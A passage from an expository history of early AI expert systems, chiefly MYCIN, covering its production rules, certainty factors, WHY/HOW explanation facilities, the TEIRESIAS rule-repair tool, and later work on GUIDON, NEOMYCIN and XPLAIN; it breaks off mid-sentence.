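# Explaining, Verifying and Validating Expert Systems: Early Assurance Work in AI

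## Rule-based expert systems and what their builders had to show

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge its builders collected from human specialists. The idea began in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, and spread over the next two decades. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) lists systems that configured VAX computers for Digital, advised on corporate tax at Coopers & Lybrand and supported loan decisions in a bank. Most such programs held their knowledge as IF-THEN rules, each short enough for a specialist to read and correct. Because people might act on the advice in decisions about drugs or money, the builders had to show that it deserved their trust. Much of the early work on how to show this centred on MYCIN, a medical program.

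### MYCIN and its rules

A group at Stanford University began MYCIN in 1972 to advise physicians on antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote the program, drawing on Bruce Buchanan's ideas about artificial intelligence and the medical knowledge of two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the project's own history, the group had first wanted a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of bad ones. They soon realized that this would require a specialist's knowledge of antibiotics, so they decided to build a program with that expertise. A study that Roberts and Visconti published in 1972 gave evidence of the need for one. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged the treatment of 340 patients on antimicrobial drugs at a community hospital, and called 13% of the decisions rational and 66%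 clearly irrational.

The physician must decide whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, work out which organism is causing it, list the drugs that might act on that organism, and choose the best one for this patient. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism with certainty. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician often chooses on partial evidence, such as how the bacteria take up a dye, their shape, and where in the body the sample came from.

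MYCIN's rules record how specialists draw conclusions from such evidence. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print Rule 009 both in LISP, the programming language of the system, and in English. The English version runs roughly as follows:

IF the Gram stain of the organism is negative, and the organism is a coccus,
THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism is *Neisseria*.

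The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two large groups. A coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes one of the causes of meningitis. Computer scientists call a rule of this form a production rule. Its IF part is the premise, its THEN part is the action, and the .8 is a measure of how strongly the specialist thought the evidence supported the conclusion.

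The full set of rules is called the rule base. MYCIN's held 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. A separate part of the program, the inference engine (or rule interpreter), chooses rules and applies them. The engine contains no medical knowledge, and the Stanford group later removed the infectious-disease rules and reused the rest, under the name EMYCIN, for systems in other fields. They also intended each rule to be an independent piece of medical knowledge, so that a specialist could add or change one without rewriting the others. The rules were only partly independent in practice, and this matters for nearly everything the builders later tried to prove.

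### Backward chaining

MYCIN's engine works mainly by backward chaining. It starts from a goal, finds rules whose conclusions would settle it, and treats the conditions of those rules as new goals. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces the start of a consultation. The top rule, Rule 092, recommends therapy if some organism requires it. To settle that condition, the engine retrieves Rule 090, under which an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy. The engine must then establish significance, which several rules bear on. One of them, Rule 038, concludes that an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule infers the site of a culture, so the engine prints a question for the physician. The answer determines whether Rule 038 applies, which in turn bears on Rule 090 and the top goal.

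If one condition of a rule fails, the engine drops the rule without checking the remaining conditions, so the questions differ from patient to patient. The program usually tries to infer a finding before asking for it, but it requests laboratory findings at once and tries to infer them only if the physician has no answer.

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a sample consultation in which the physician types UNKNOWN for an organism's identity, then enters a negative Gram stain and a rod shape. The rod shape rules out Rule 009, which requires a coccus, while rules about Gram-negative rods can still apply. After about fifty questions, the program lists four likely identities and recommends gentamicin, which covers all of them.

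An engine can also use forward chaining, which works from the data to whatever conclusions follow. Forward and backward chaining can establish the same conclusions, but their consultations are very different because a backward-chaining program always has a current goal that each question serves. MYCIN depends on this to answer users who type WHY or HOW.

### Certainty factors

Cohen and Axline qualified their conclusions with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", and the builders needed a way to carry this uncertainty through a chain of rules. The builders used the certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 attached to a conclusion. A value of +1 means that the conclusion is definitely true, −1 that it is definitely false, and 0 that there is no evidence either way or that the evidence balances.

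Shortliffe works through a rule with three conditions: the organism is Gram-negative, it is a rod, and it grows in air. The rule's own factor is .8. Suppose the program holds the three conditions with certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6. The premise takes the value of its weakest condition, .6, and the engine multiplies this by the factor of the rule, which gives .48 for the conclusion. A second rule may then support the same conclusion. If *a* and *b* are the two positive factors, the combined factor is

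*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

The first piece of evidence leaves a gap of 1 − *a* below certainty, and the second closes a fraction *b* of that gap. If the first rule contributes .48 and the second .5, the result is .48 + .5 × .52 = .74. The order of the rules makes no difference. The engine treats any value of .2 or less as unknown, a cutoff the group added to keep the program from pursuing weak leads.

MYCIN's builders began with probabilities and Bayes' rule, the usual method in medical diagnosis programs, but moved away from a purely probabilistic approach. Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model* attributes most of researchers' reluctance to use probability theory to worries about its practical limits, and describes MYCIN's certainty factors as the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems since then. Their popularity did not rest on firm theory. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and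 Certainty Factors*, Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital set out the assumptions that certainty factors require if they are interpreted in terms of probability. Shortliffe made several of the same points in an internal memo of January 1976. Much later, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended a representation with a proper basis in probability.

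Simple arithmetic shows some of the trouble. Ten rules that each lend a conclusion a factor of .2, a level the engine ignores when it stands alone, together bring it to about .89. Logically equivalent rules can also give different results. Suppose a specialist believes that any of three findings supports a diagnosis at .6. When all three are present, one rule with an OR in its premise yields .6, while three separate rules, the form the group encouraged, yield about .94.

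It is also unclear what the number measures. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the project's history, concedes that a factor might mix the strength of an association, the rule writer's doubts about the rule, and the harm of missing a dangerous organism. The rule that suggests *Pseudomonas* in a burned patient omits other possible organisms because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A sensible physician would make the same allowance, but nobody reading the rule could tell how much of its number reflects how often *Pseudomonas* is the cause and how much reflects caution.

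The group argued about this. In February 1976 Victor Yu was writing rules for meningitis, many with factors below the .2 cutoff. He had adjusted the factors while working out a scale that suited the cutoff and the combining formula. William Clancey objected that a rule below the cutoff mattered only through what other rules might add to it. Janice Aikins passed on a remark by Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, that even if the Stanford specialists agreed on the numbers, East Coast specialists probably would not.

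In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper then tested how much the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered by rounding them all to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When the only values allowed were 0, .5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. The chapter's explanation is that one drug often covers many organisms. The result suggests that MYCIN's drug choices did not depend heavily on exact values, though ten cases are few, and rounding would matter more in a field without broad-spectrum remedies. The test also did not check whether the rules themselves were correct, for example whether a rule named the wrong organism.

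### ONCOCIN

In 1981 Shortliffe's group described a second medical system, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy. Cancer centres treat many patients under protocols, which are written plans for experiments comparing treatments. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* reports that one protocol often fills 40 to 60 pages and that a major centre may run 30 to 60 of them, so busy physicians rely on memory for doses and tests. ONCOCIN stored each patient's record from visit to visit and recommended the next treatment. One of its rules sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous one when a patient with acceptable blood counts restarts treatment after an aborted cycle. The system combined forward and backward chaining, and its builders had not yet needed certainty factors. They also wrote a program to check the rules for consistency and completeness.

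Much of ONCOCIN's knowledge already existed in written protocols, so a reader could check a rule against the protocol it came from. MYCIN's builders had no such document. ONCOCIN's protocols, however, lacked detailed guidance for hard cases. When a patient reacted badly to the drug vincristine, for example, the physician was instructed to "consider" a substitute but was given no criteria for deciding.

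### Why the advice needed assurance, and of what kind

Scott and colleagues divide MYCIN's knowledge into facts and judgments. One fact is that blood is normally a sterile site, which is true by definition for every patient. Rule 009 is a judgment, and a specialist could reject it, or its certainty factor of .8, without making a demonstrable error. The inference engine could therefore work perfectly and still pass on a bad judgment. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) treats missing data, suspect data and unreliable knowledge as normal in many diagnostic tasks.

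O'Keefe and O'Leary argued that expert systems are hard to assess because each is both software and a model of human knowledge. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a published standard to meet, and one wrong translation proves it faulty. A model is never perfect, and whether it is good enough depends on its use. For many expert systems, there was also no agreed answer to compare with the output. MYCIN had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, when competent physicians might choose differently. The protocols behind ONCOCIN existed because nobody yet knew the best therapy for most cancers. Tax advice is text, so its error cannot be calculated by subtracting it from a correct answer. The programs also kept growing as their builders came to understand the task, which made it hard to say when one was ready to test.

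MYCIN's builders set themselves a modest standard. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to state whether they were modelling how physicians think or how physicians ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted decisions comparable to those of experts and intelligible to both experts and practising physicians. They therefore had to show at least two separate things, that the decisions were good enough and that people could follow them.

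Rule 009 can help distinguish the tasks facing builders of expert systems. Suppose MYCIN infers that an organism may be *Neisseria* and recommends a drug on that basis.

- Explanation is the task of showing the physician how the program arrived there, for instance by displaying Rule 009 and the findings that satisfied it.
- Verification is a search for internal errors in the rule base, such as a second rule that draws a contradictory conclusion from the same stain and shape.
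- Validation is a test of the advice itself: would infectious-disease specialists accept this drug for this patient, and how often does the program do as well as they do?
- Responsibility is the question of who answers for the harm if the physician follows the advice and the patient suffers by it.

Success at one task does not ensure success at another. A rule base can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about medicine throughout, and a few contradictions need not prevent good advice in the cases that arise. A physician may fully understand an explanation and see from it that the program is wrong. Good average performance does not settle who should pay when the system fails, and O'Keefe and O'Leary report that worries about liability had already hampered the introduction of medical and income-tax systems.

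Writers in this period used "verification", "validation" and "evaluation" inconsistently. According to a common slogan, which O'Keefe helped to spread in 1987, verification means "building the system right" and validation means "building the right system". The slogan is memorable but vague, since the right system might be the one that gives accurate advice or the one that users want. Software engineers commonly included "correctness" in their definition of verification, which a reader could take to cover the truth of the rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary apply it to structural faults in the rule base, such as conflicting or circular rules. They reserve "evaluation" for whether a system is worth its cost, and complain that others use the word for validation. The MYCIN group used it that way, as their "evaluations" were mostly tests of how good the program's advice was.

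Here, verification means checking the rule base for internal errors, and validation means testing whether the advice is good enough for its purpose, regardless of the terms used in a given study.

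## Tracing a conclusion back through the rules

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool for its programmer, Shortliffe. In the early program, every question to the physician came from a rule that the inference engine was trying to apply, so Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed that rule in LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group agreed that displaying the rule in English would help justify the question to a physician. They wrote a translator, and when the first journal article on MYCIN came out in 1973, a user could respond to a question by typing RULE and read the current rule in English. The group describe this in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the project's history.

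At about the same time, Gorry published an essay that the group later considered a landmark. He reviewed an M.I.T. program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a method that weighs outcomes by their probability and value. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. He wanted a program that could show an expert the steps of a deduction and the facts behind it, in terms a physician understood, so that the expert could correct a bad step. He also wanted users to be able to find out easily what the program knew about a subject. RULE fell well short of this because it printed only a single rule, without the goal that the rule served.

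Randall Davis, who had joined the project by then, turned RULE into WHY, which a user could type repeatedly to climb from the current question to the program's top goal. He also added HOW, which goes down the branches below a goal. The 1978 version of MYCIN, recorded in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, still offered RULE for the current rule, along with WHY for the reasoning behind it.

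By October 1975 the group were presenting explanation as a founding requirement. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) wrote that the system must not be a "black box" that printed orders to its user, and that this was perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic reasoning over a purely statistical method. This account may make the design look more deliberate than it was. In the later history, the writers could not recall when the idea first came up and warned that explanation had not been a primary focus at the start.

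### Templates and the history tree

MYCIN stores each rule as a short piece of LISP, which the engine runs directly. The premise of Rule 009 calls the function SAME twice, once for the Gram stain and once for the organism's shape, and the rule's action calls the function CONCLUDE. The rule writers drew on a library of 60 such building blocks, and this small vocabulary made translation practical.

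Each function has a template that gives the meaning and order of its arguments. The template for CONCLUDE has five places: the object (here an organism), the attribute (its identity), the value (*Neisseria*), the certainty of the premise, and the rule's certainty factor. To print a rule in English, the program fills the blanks in a stock phrase for each function, so a specialist who adds a rule made of existing functions doesn't have to write an explanation for it.

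The templates also let the program search its rules by content. For every attribute, MYCIN keeps one list of the rules that use it and another of the rules that draw conclusions about it. If a user wants the rules that can identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the program takes the list of rules that draw conclusions about identity and keeps those, such as Rule 009, where the value is *Neisseria*.

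Explaining a particular consultation also requires a record of it. As MYCIN runs, it builds a history tree in which each node is a goal. The node records any question MYCIN asked the physician about that goal, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule needs a fact that MYCIN has not yet looked for, finding that fact becomes a new goal on a branch below the rule. Scott and colleagues show part of such a tree, in which the top goal is to identify the first organism. MYCIN tries Rule 003 for that goal, and the rule needs the organism's category. To find the category, it tries Rule 037, which needs to know whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

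The programmers wrote their knowledge of how the inference engine worked into a set of routines, which they called specialists, each answering one type of question. The explanation programs never examined the engine's code. Some specialists made up the reasoning status checker, which answered WHY and HOW questions during a consultation. The rest made up the general question answerer, which took questions in English.

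### Question 15: WHY and HOW

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering. WHY could mean several things, so the program first prints the meaning it will assume, which is why it is important to know whether the infection began in hospital. It then prints the goal one level up, which is to determine the category of the organism, and Rule 037, which connects the question to that goal.

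The display separates the conditions the program has already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is Gram-negative, a rod, and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without air. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Rule 037 also gives slight support (.1) to *Pseudomonas*, and the program prints this last because it is irrelevant to the current goal.

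The physician types WHY again, and the program moves up a level. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it to find the organism's identity. One condition of Rule 003 already holds because the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism and a member of its category also respond to air in the same way, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that this member is the organism's identity. If the physician keeps typing WHY, the program reaches the top of the tree. In the 1978 typescript, a physician asks why MYCIN needs to know about burns, and the second WHY brings up Rule 092, the top rule, which recommends therapy.

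HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. The program numbers every statement in its answers, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to find out how it established that the organism is facultative. It replies that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing only without air). For HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question, 11, at which the physician entered the result. A physician who finds a wrong entry this way can type CHANGE and the question number, and the program will reconsider the case from the beginning.

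HOW also works on unfinished goals. In an example from *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on the design of Davis's explanation program, the reply names the rule the engine is using, one that has already led to a conclusion, and one it will try later.

The answers can give little detail when many rules contribute. In the 1978 typescript, the physician uses HOW to ask why MYCIN concluded that a case of meningitis was bacterial. The program lists seven rules by number with the strength of the evidence from each, but doesn't print the rules' contents. A running total is easier to check. Scott and colleagues print one from another consultation, in which Rule 003 raises the certainty that an organism is *E. coli* from .55 to .74. The rule added .19 out of a possible .45, so by the formula for combining certainty factors it contributed a factor of about .42. The same answer includes a reminder that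 the physician had earlier suggested *E. coli* at .3, so part of the program's confidence came from the physician's own guess.

### Questions in English

Shortliffe also wanted physicians to question the program in their own words after it had given its advice. He did not want to do new research on language. Ken Colby, who was then building the conversation program PARRY at Stanford, suggested that Shortliffe use existing keyword methods and take advantage of the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease. Carli Scott later extended the result, first as a master's project.

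A physician might ask, "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" A contaminant is an organism that got into the sample by accident and has nothing to do with the illness. The program replaces each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, so "decide" becomes "conclude". It then compares the result with about 50 patterns. One pattern marks the question as a request for rules and "an organism is a contaminant" as the conclusion they must reach. Each remaining word adds weight to the attributes it might refer to. CONTAMINANT scores 4 and several unrelated attributes score 1, and the program drops the low-scoring ones. It lists the ten rules that draw a conclusion about contaminants, and the physician can pick one.

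Questions about a single case go through the same steps, but the physician must name the organism or culture, as in "ORGANISM-1". The program uses that name to distinguish a question about this patient from one about medicine in general. None of these steps amounts to understanding. The techniques, which Scott and colleagues called crude, worked because most technical words in the field have only one meaning.

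### Why the program did not reach a conclusion

A physician who disagrees with the advice will often want to know why the program did not reach some other diagnosis. The history tree has no node for a conclusion the engine never drew, so the program first searches the rule base for every rule that could have led to that conclusion, then looks in the history tree for what stopped each one.

In Scott and colleagues' example, the physician asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified it, and the program offers to explain why the rule failed. The rule requires a coccus, and the program had already recorded this condition as false, so it never tried the rule. The physician then asks why the organism is not a coccus. The program replies that the organism is definitely a rod, and that certainty about one shape excludes the others.

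Other questions concern facts that the program never looked for. One physician asks whether MYCIN found out about a blood count. It had not, because only Rule 109 uses the blood count, and the engine would have needed that rule only to decide whether the organism was a contaminant. The physician must ask a second question to learn why the contaminant issue never arose. Six rules could have raised it, and the one the physician picks, Rule 159, had failed because MYCIN did not suspect the bacterium that rule concerns. All the information is available, but the physician must look for it one rule at a time.

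The engine also skips rules that would make it reason in a circle, and the question answerer can print the circle. In one case the program was looking for the organism's identity and tried Rule 021, which required information about an earlier organism that might be the same. Rule 005 could supply that information given the organism's response to air, Rule 031 could determine the response to air given the category, and Rule 112 could determine the category, but only from the identity the program was trying to find.

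All these answers depend on the rules specialists have written. If nobody has written the rule that would have led to the right diagnosis, the program can report only that the existing rules failed, and a person has to notice that it is missing.

### Repairing the rule base with TEIRESIAS

To help specialists do this, Davis built TEIRESIAS, a system for medical experts who could not program. He named it after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*. One half of the system gave explanations in response to WHY and HOW, and the other took in new rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session from December 1975.

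MYCIN has attributed a patient's bloodstream infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*, but the expert thinks the list should include *Klebsiella* and a species of *Proteus* instead of *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS offers to guide him to the fault or let him find it himself. He finds it unaided in *Explanation*, but chooses to be guided in *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) and in the 1979 version.

TEIRESIAS starts from the wrong conclusion and displays the rule behind it. Rule 184 gives weak support (.3) to *Pseudomonas* when an organism is a facultative Gram-negative rod of unknown category. The expert accepts the rule but says it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have worked out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that might have established this and marks the condition that failed in each. Rule 116 applies only when the Gram stain is unknown,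 and Rule 050 only when the patient caught the infection in hospital. The expert judges both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied here, so a rule is missing.

The expert types a new rule in English: if the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of .8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS at first turns the two conditions into four, and the expert corrects them in a simple editor. TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with existing ones. Most rules about an organism's category that mention the infection and the site also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposes adding the condition that it entered through the gut, and the expert accepts.

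TEIRESIAS stores the rule as Rule 383, with the expert's reason for adding it, and reruns the consultation from the saved answers. MYCIN now identifies *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule corrects all three errors because, once the category is known, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule that had failed because the category was unknown now adds the two missing organisms.

The session is good evidence that a person can follow a trace back to a gap in the rules, but poor evidence that physicians could do so unaided. Davis, who designed the program, had created the fault by deleting a rule, and he was probably also the expert at the keyboard, since the program addresses its user as Dr. Davis. The deleted rule may have been Rule 037, from the consultation about question 15, which would have fitted this patient but is not among the rules that TEIRESIAS displays.

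The repair is also flawed. Rule 383, as printed, has no condition on stain or shape, so it could lend .8 to Enterobacteriaceae, a family of Gram-negative rods, when another patient has a Gram-positive organism in the blood. The rule passed TEIRESIAS's checks that its conditions did not contradict one another and that the answer for this patient was now right. A trace helps an expert find why one case went wrong, but it gives little information about how the correction will affect other cases.

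### What made the trace faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. MYCIN's explanations were faithful for two reasons. The engine wrote the history tree while it worked, so the program did not have to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. The program also translated for the physician the same LISP rules that the engine had run, so if a specialist changed a rule, the explanation changed too. Davis and colleagues pointed out in 1975 that one part of the system was reading the code that another part executed.

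*Explanation* describes the design as four decisions. The designer chooses the smallest step worth explaining, here the use of one rule, and makes the engine record every such step. He then picks a framework in which a person can understand the record, here the tree of goals, and writes a program to interpret the record in those terms. Accuracy came first among the design criteria, ahead of ease of understanding. The chapter describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour, which Davis resisted because a flattering account would have been useless for debugging.

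The record was incomplete in places. Some rule writers had ordered a rule's conditions so that the engine would pursue certain facts first. The system did not record which rules they had ordered this way, so an explanation would present the order as though it had no purpose. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine with its own mechanisms, and a user who typed WHY at one of them could see some puzzling operations. In the 1978 typescript, typing WHY at the question about the patient's race brings the reply that race is one of five standard items that identify a patient.

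How well the method worked also depended on the kind of reasoning. A list of rules makes sense to a physician because specialists wrote the rules in their own terms. According to the same chapter, replaying the arithmetic in an analysis of an electrical network would teach the reader little physics, and a physician probably could not follow a program that computed probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The designers had to plan for explanation early because nobody knew how to add it to an arbitrary program later. The same difficulty arises with models that learn from data and contain no written rules.

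### The purposes of explanation, and where MYCIN fell short

In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Buchanan and Shortliffe list five overlapping reasons for an expert system to explain its reasoning. The first is understanding, since builders and users need to know what the rule base contains to maintain it and use it well. The second is debugging, because builders add rules a few at a time. The third is education, which gives users a reason to come back. The fourth is acceptance, because potential users and managers who have followed the reasoning on several test cases will be readier to trust the program on new ones. The fifth is persuasion in a single case, because a physician is morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, and so must understand it and may need convincing.

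The printed sessions best support the use of explanations for debugging. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how an expert can use explanations to check the program's reasoning and find rules that need refinement. Persuasion is harder to reconcile with the other purposes of explanation, because the explanation that persuades a physician may not be the most accurate one. Experiments with users were needed to find out whether explanations helped physicians.

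In 1979 and 1980 the Stanford group held a seminar on cases in which MYCIN had answered a user's question badly. One cause was that the program had no memory of the conversation. Physicians had to name the organism or culture in full in every question, even if they had just been discussing it. MYCIN could not work out what "it" referred to in a question like "Why isn't it a streptococcus?"

A second cause was that the program misinterpreted users' questions. The group found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew, what information the program had collected about the patient, and what the two had already discussed. A physician who asks why MYCIN wants information about burns may be looking for the rule that uses the answer or the medical connection between burns and meningitis, or she may be objecting that the patient's record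 already rules burns out. MYCIN would normally answer her WHY by naming a goal and a rule. It printed its interpretation of the question first, so she could see when it was wrong, but she could correct it only by rephrasing the question.

Even with better language handling, a physician who wanted the medical connection would not have found it in most rules, because the rule base largely lacked support knowledge. Support knowledge is the facts or mechanisms that make a rule correct.

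## Explaining why the rules are right

When a user asked WHY MYCIN wanted a fact, the program displayed a rule that used it. A physician who doubted the rule learned only that the program contained it. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, soon met this problem. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) recalls an essay he wrote that April about the rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct, and he wondered in what sense MYCIN was reasoning if it did not understand the rule either.

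### What GUIDON could not teach

Clancey later built GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules. He expected the work to be routine because specialists had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already print them in English. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could help a student.

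Rule 543 illustrates the difficulty. It covers bacterial meningitis when the physician has only circumstantial evidence about the organism. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) and *Pseudomonas* (.1). A student who reads it learns that steroids point to these three bacteria. She does not learn why steroids matter, what the bacteria have in common, or why MYCIN asks about steroids when it does. Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds:

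- Support knowledge for this rule is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- Structural knowledge is the classification that ties the rule to others. The three bacteria are Gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, and steroid treatment is one of several conditions that make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. MYCIN's rule base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.
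- Strategic knowledge is the plan that puts hypotheses and questions in order. The plan behind Rule 543 is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes.

MYCIN contained some strategy, but it was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 535, for example, links alcoholism to two causes of meningitis. Its conditions are, in order, that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The first two conditions lead the engine from the general diagnosis to the specific one, and the age condition keeps the system from asking the physician whether a child is an alcoholic. The rule does not distinguish these three conditions from alcoholism, which is the actual evidence.

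Elsewhere the order was arbitrary. The engine tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. When MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, it was because rule 535 had been entered before rule 543. A student who copied the sequence of questions would partly be copying the order of data entry.

### The tetracycline rule

In Clancey's 1983 account, the rule forbids tetracycline for patients under 8. (In his recollection of the 1975 essay, the age is 7.) Tetracycline settles in a child's developing bones through a process called chelation. This blackens the permanent teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body, so the physician should not give the drug. The rule includes only the child's age and the ban on the drug, not the reasoning that connects them.

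Leaving out the middle steps does no harm in ordinary cases, because they are the same for every child. Specialists skip them too. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. This complicates the idea that a builder could recover support knowledge just by questioning the specialist more closely, since the specialist may never have learned some of it.

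The middle steps matter when the case is unusual. A physician who knows that the danger is discoloured teeth can see that a life-threatening infection may outweigh it, and deliberately break the rule. MYCIN had no way to make that judgment. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that patients were normally exposed to by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area and infected people who had not made the trip. Someone who knows how the disease spreads can explain these cases, although they violate the usual association with travel.

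It is hard to say how much of the mechanism an explanation should include, because a teacher can break every step into smaller ones. The tetracycline chain, for example, soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey proposed that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a pattern they already know. Most of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic involved an undesirable change in the body, and few readers who learn that tetracycline discolours teeth will ask why that is bad.

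He wrote a small program to try the idea on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program restated each rule as part of a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs, and that an alcoholic is a compromised host. The reader still had to know that the bacterium, *Diplococcus*, normally lives in the mouth and throat and travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

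Some rules rest on a definition or on common knowledge, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, and pointing that out is enough to justify them. For causal rules, Clancey argued against writing the whole mechanism into the rule base for the engine to reason through, because physicians often cannot observe the intermediate steps. They usually infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis. A program that had to confirm each step would diagnose badly, so he concluded that support knowledge should be stored beside the rules, even though it partly repeats them.

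### NEOMYCIN and the separation of strategy from medicine

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make the strategy and structure explicit. MYCIN already allowed metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One of Davis's metarules for pelvic abscess put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules that mention Gram-positive rods. The reason for this order is that a physician should consider common causes first, but the metarule names only the organisms. Every infection would need its own version, and a student could see examples of the principle without ever being told what it is.

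NEOMYCIN's metarules contain no medical terms. One of them reads, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." The medical facts are in a separate classification of diseases, with labels such as "unusual causes" that the metarules can refer to. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its unusual causes, finds Gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, adds them to its list of hypotheses and pursues each in turn. A low white-cell count would be evidence for Gram-negative rods, but the program first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because a physician would begin with the broader question.

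The design gives each question a place in a plan, and a program can report the plan in general terms that also apply to other diseases. The report is faithful because it describes the metarules that the engine runs. It is still incomplete, because nobody has justified the order of some of the metarules, and Clancey found no support knowledge in any of the expert systems he compared.

To build NEOMYCIN, the team spent many hours with the original rule authors working out what each condition was for. This effort supports Clancey's complaint in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that people other than the authors found the rules difficult to modify. Clancey also warned that the method turns an expert into a taxonomist of his own knowledge, which the expert may need considerable help to do.

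### XPLAIN: generating the program and keeping the reasons

While Clancey was analyzing existing rules, William Swartout at M.I.T. tried to record the reasons behind a program as it was being written. He worked on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not far above the effective one. Gorry, Stephen Pauker and Howard Silverman had built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses, and Swartout had added an explanation facility that translated its code into English.

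In spring 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the adviser and ask their questions aloud. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated a figure, and the existing facility could answer those. Others asked for a justification. When one user wanted to know why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer. The programmer had used the fact to write the code, but the code worked without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

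Translated code was also hard to read. For a patient with myxedema, a disease of an underactive thyroid, the old adviser printed that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but it never plainly stated that it was lowering the dose.

Swartout's (1983) solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advisory program and records how it did so. It divides the necessary knowledge into two parts. The first, the domain model, holds facts about cause and effect but doesn't state what a physician should do. For example, too much calcium in the blood, too little potassium, and digitalis each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

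The domain principles supply the methods. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity, somewhat simplified, has three parts:

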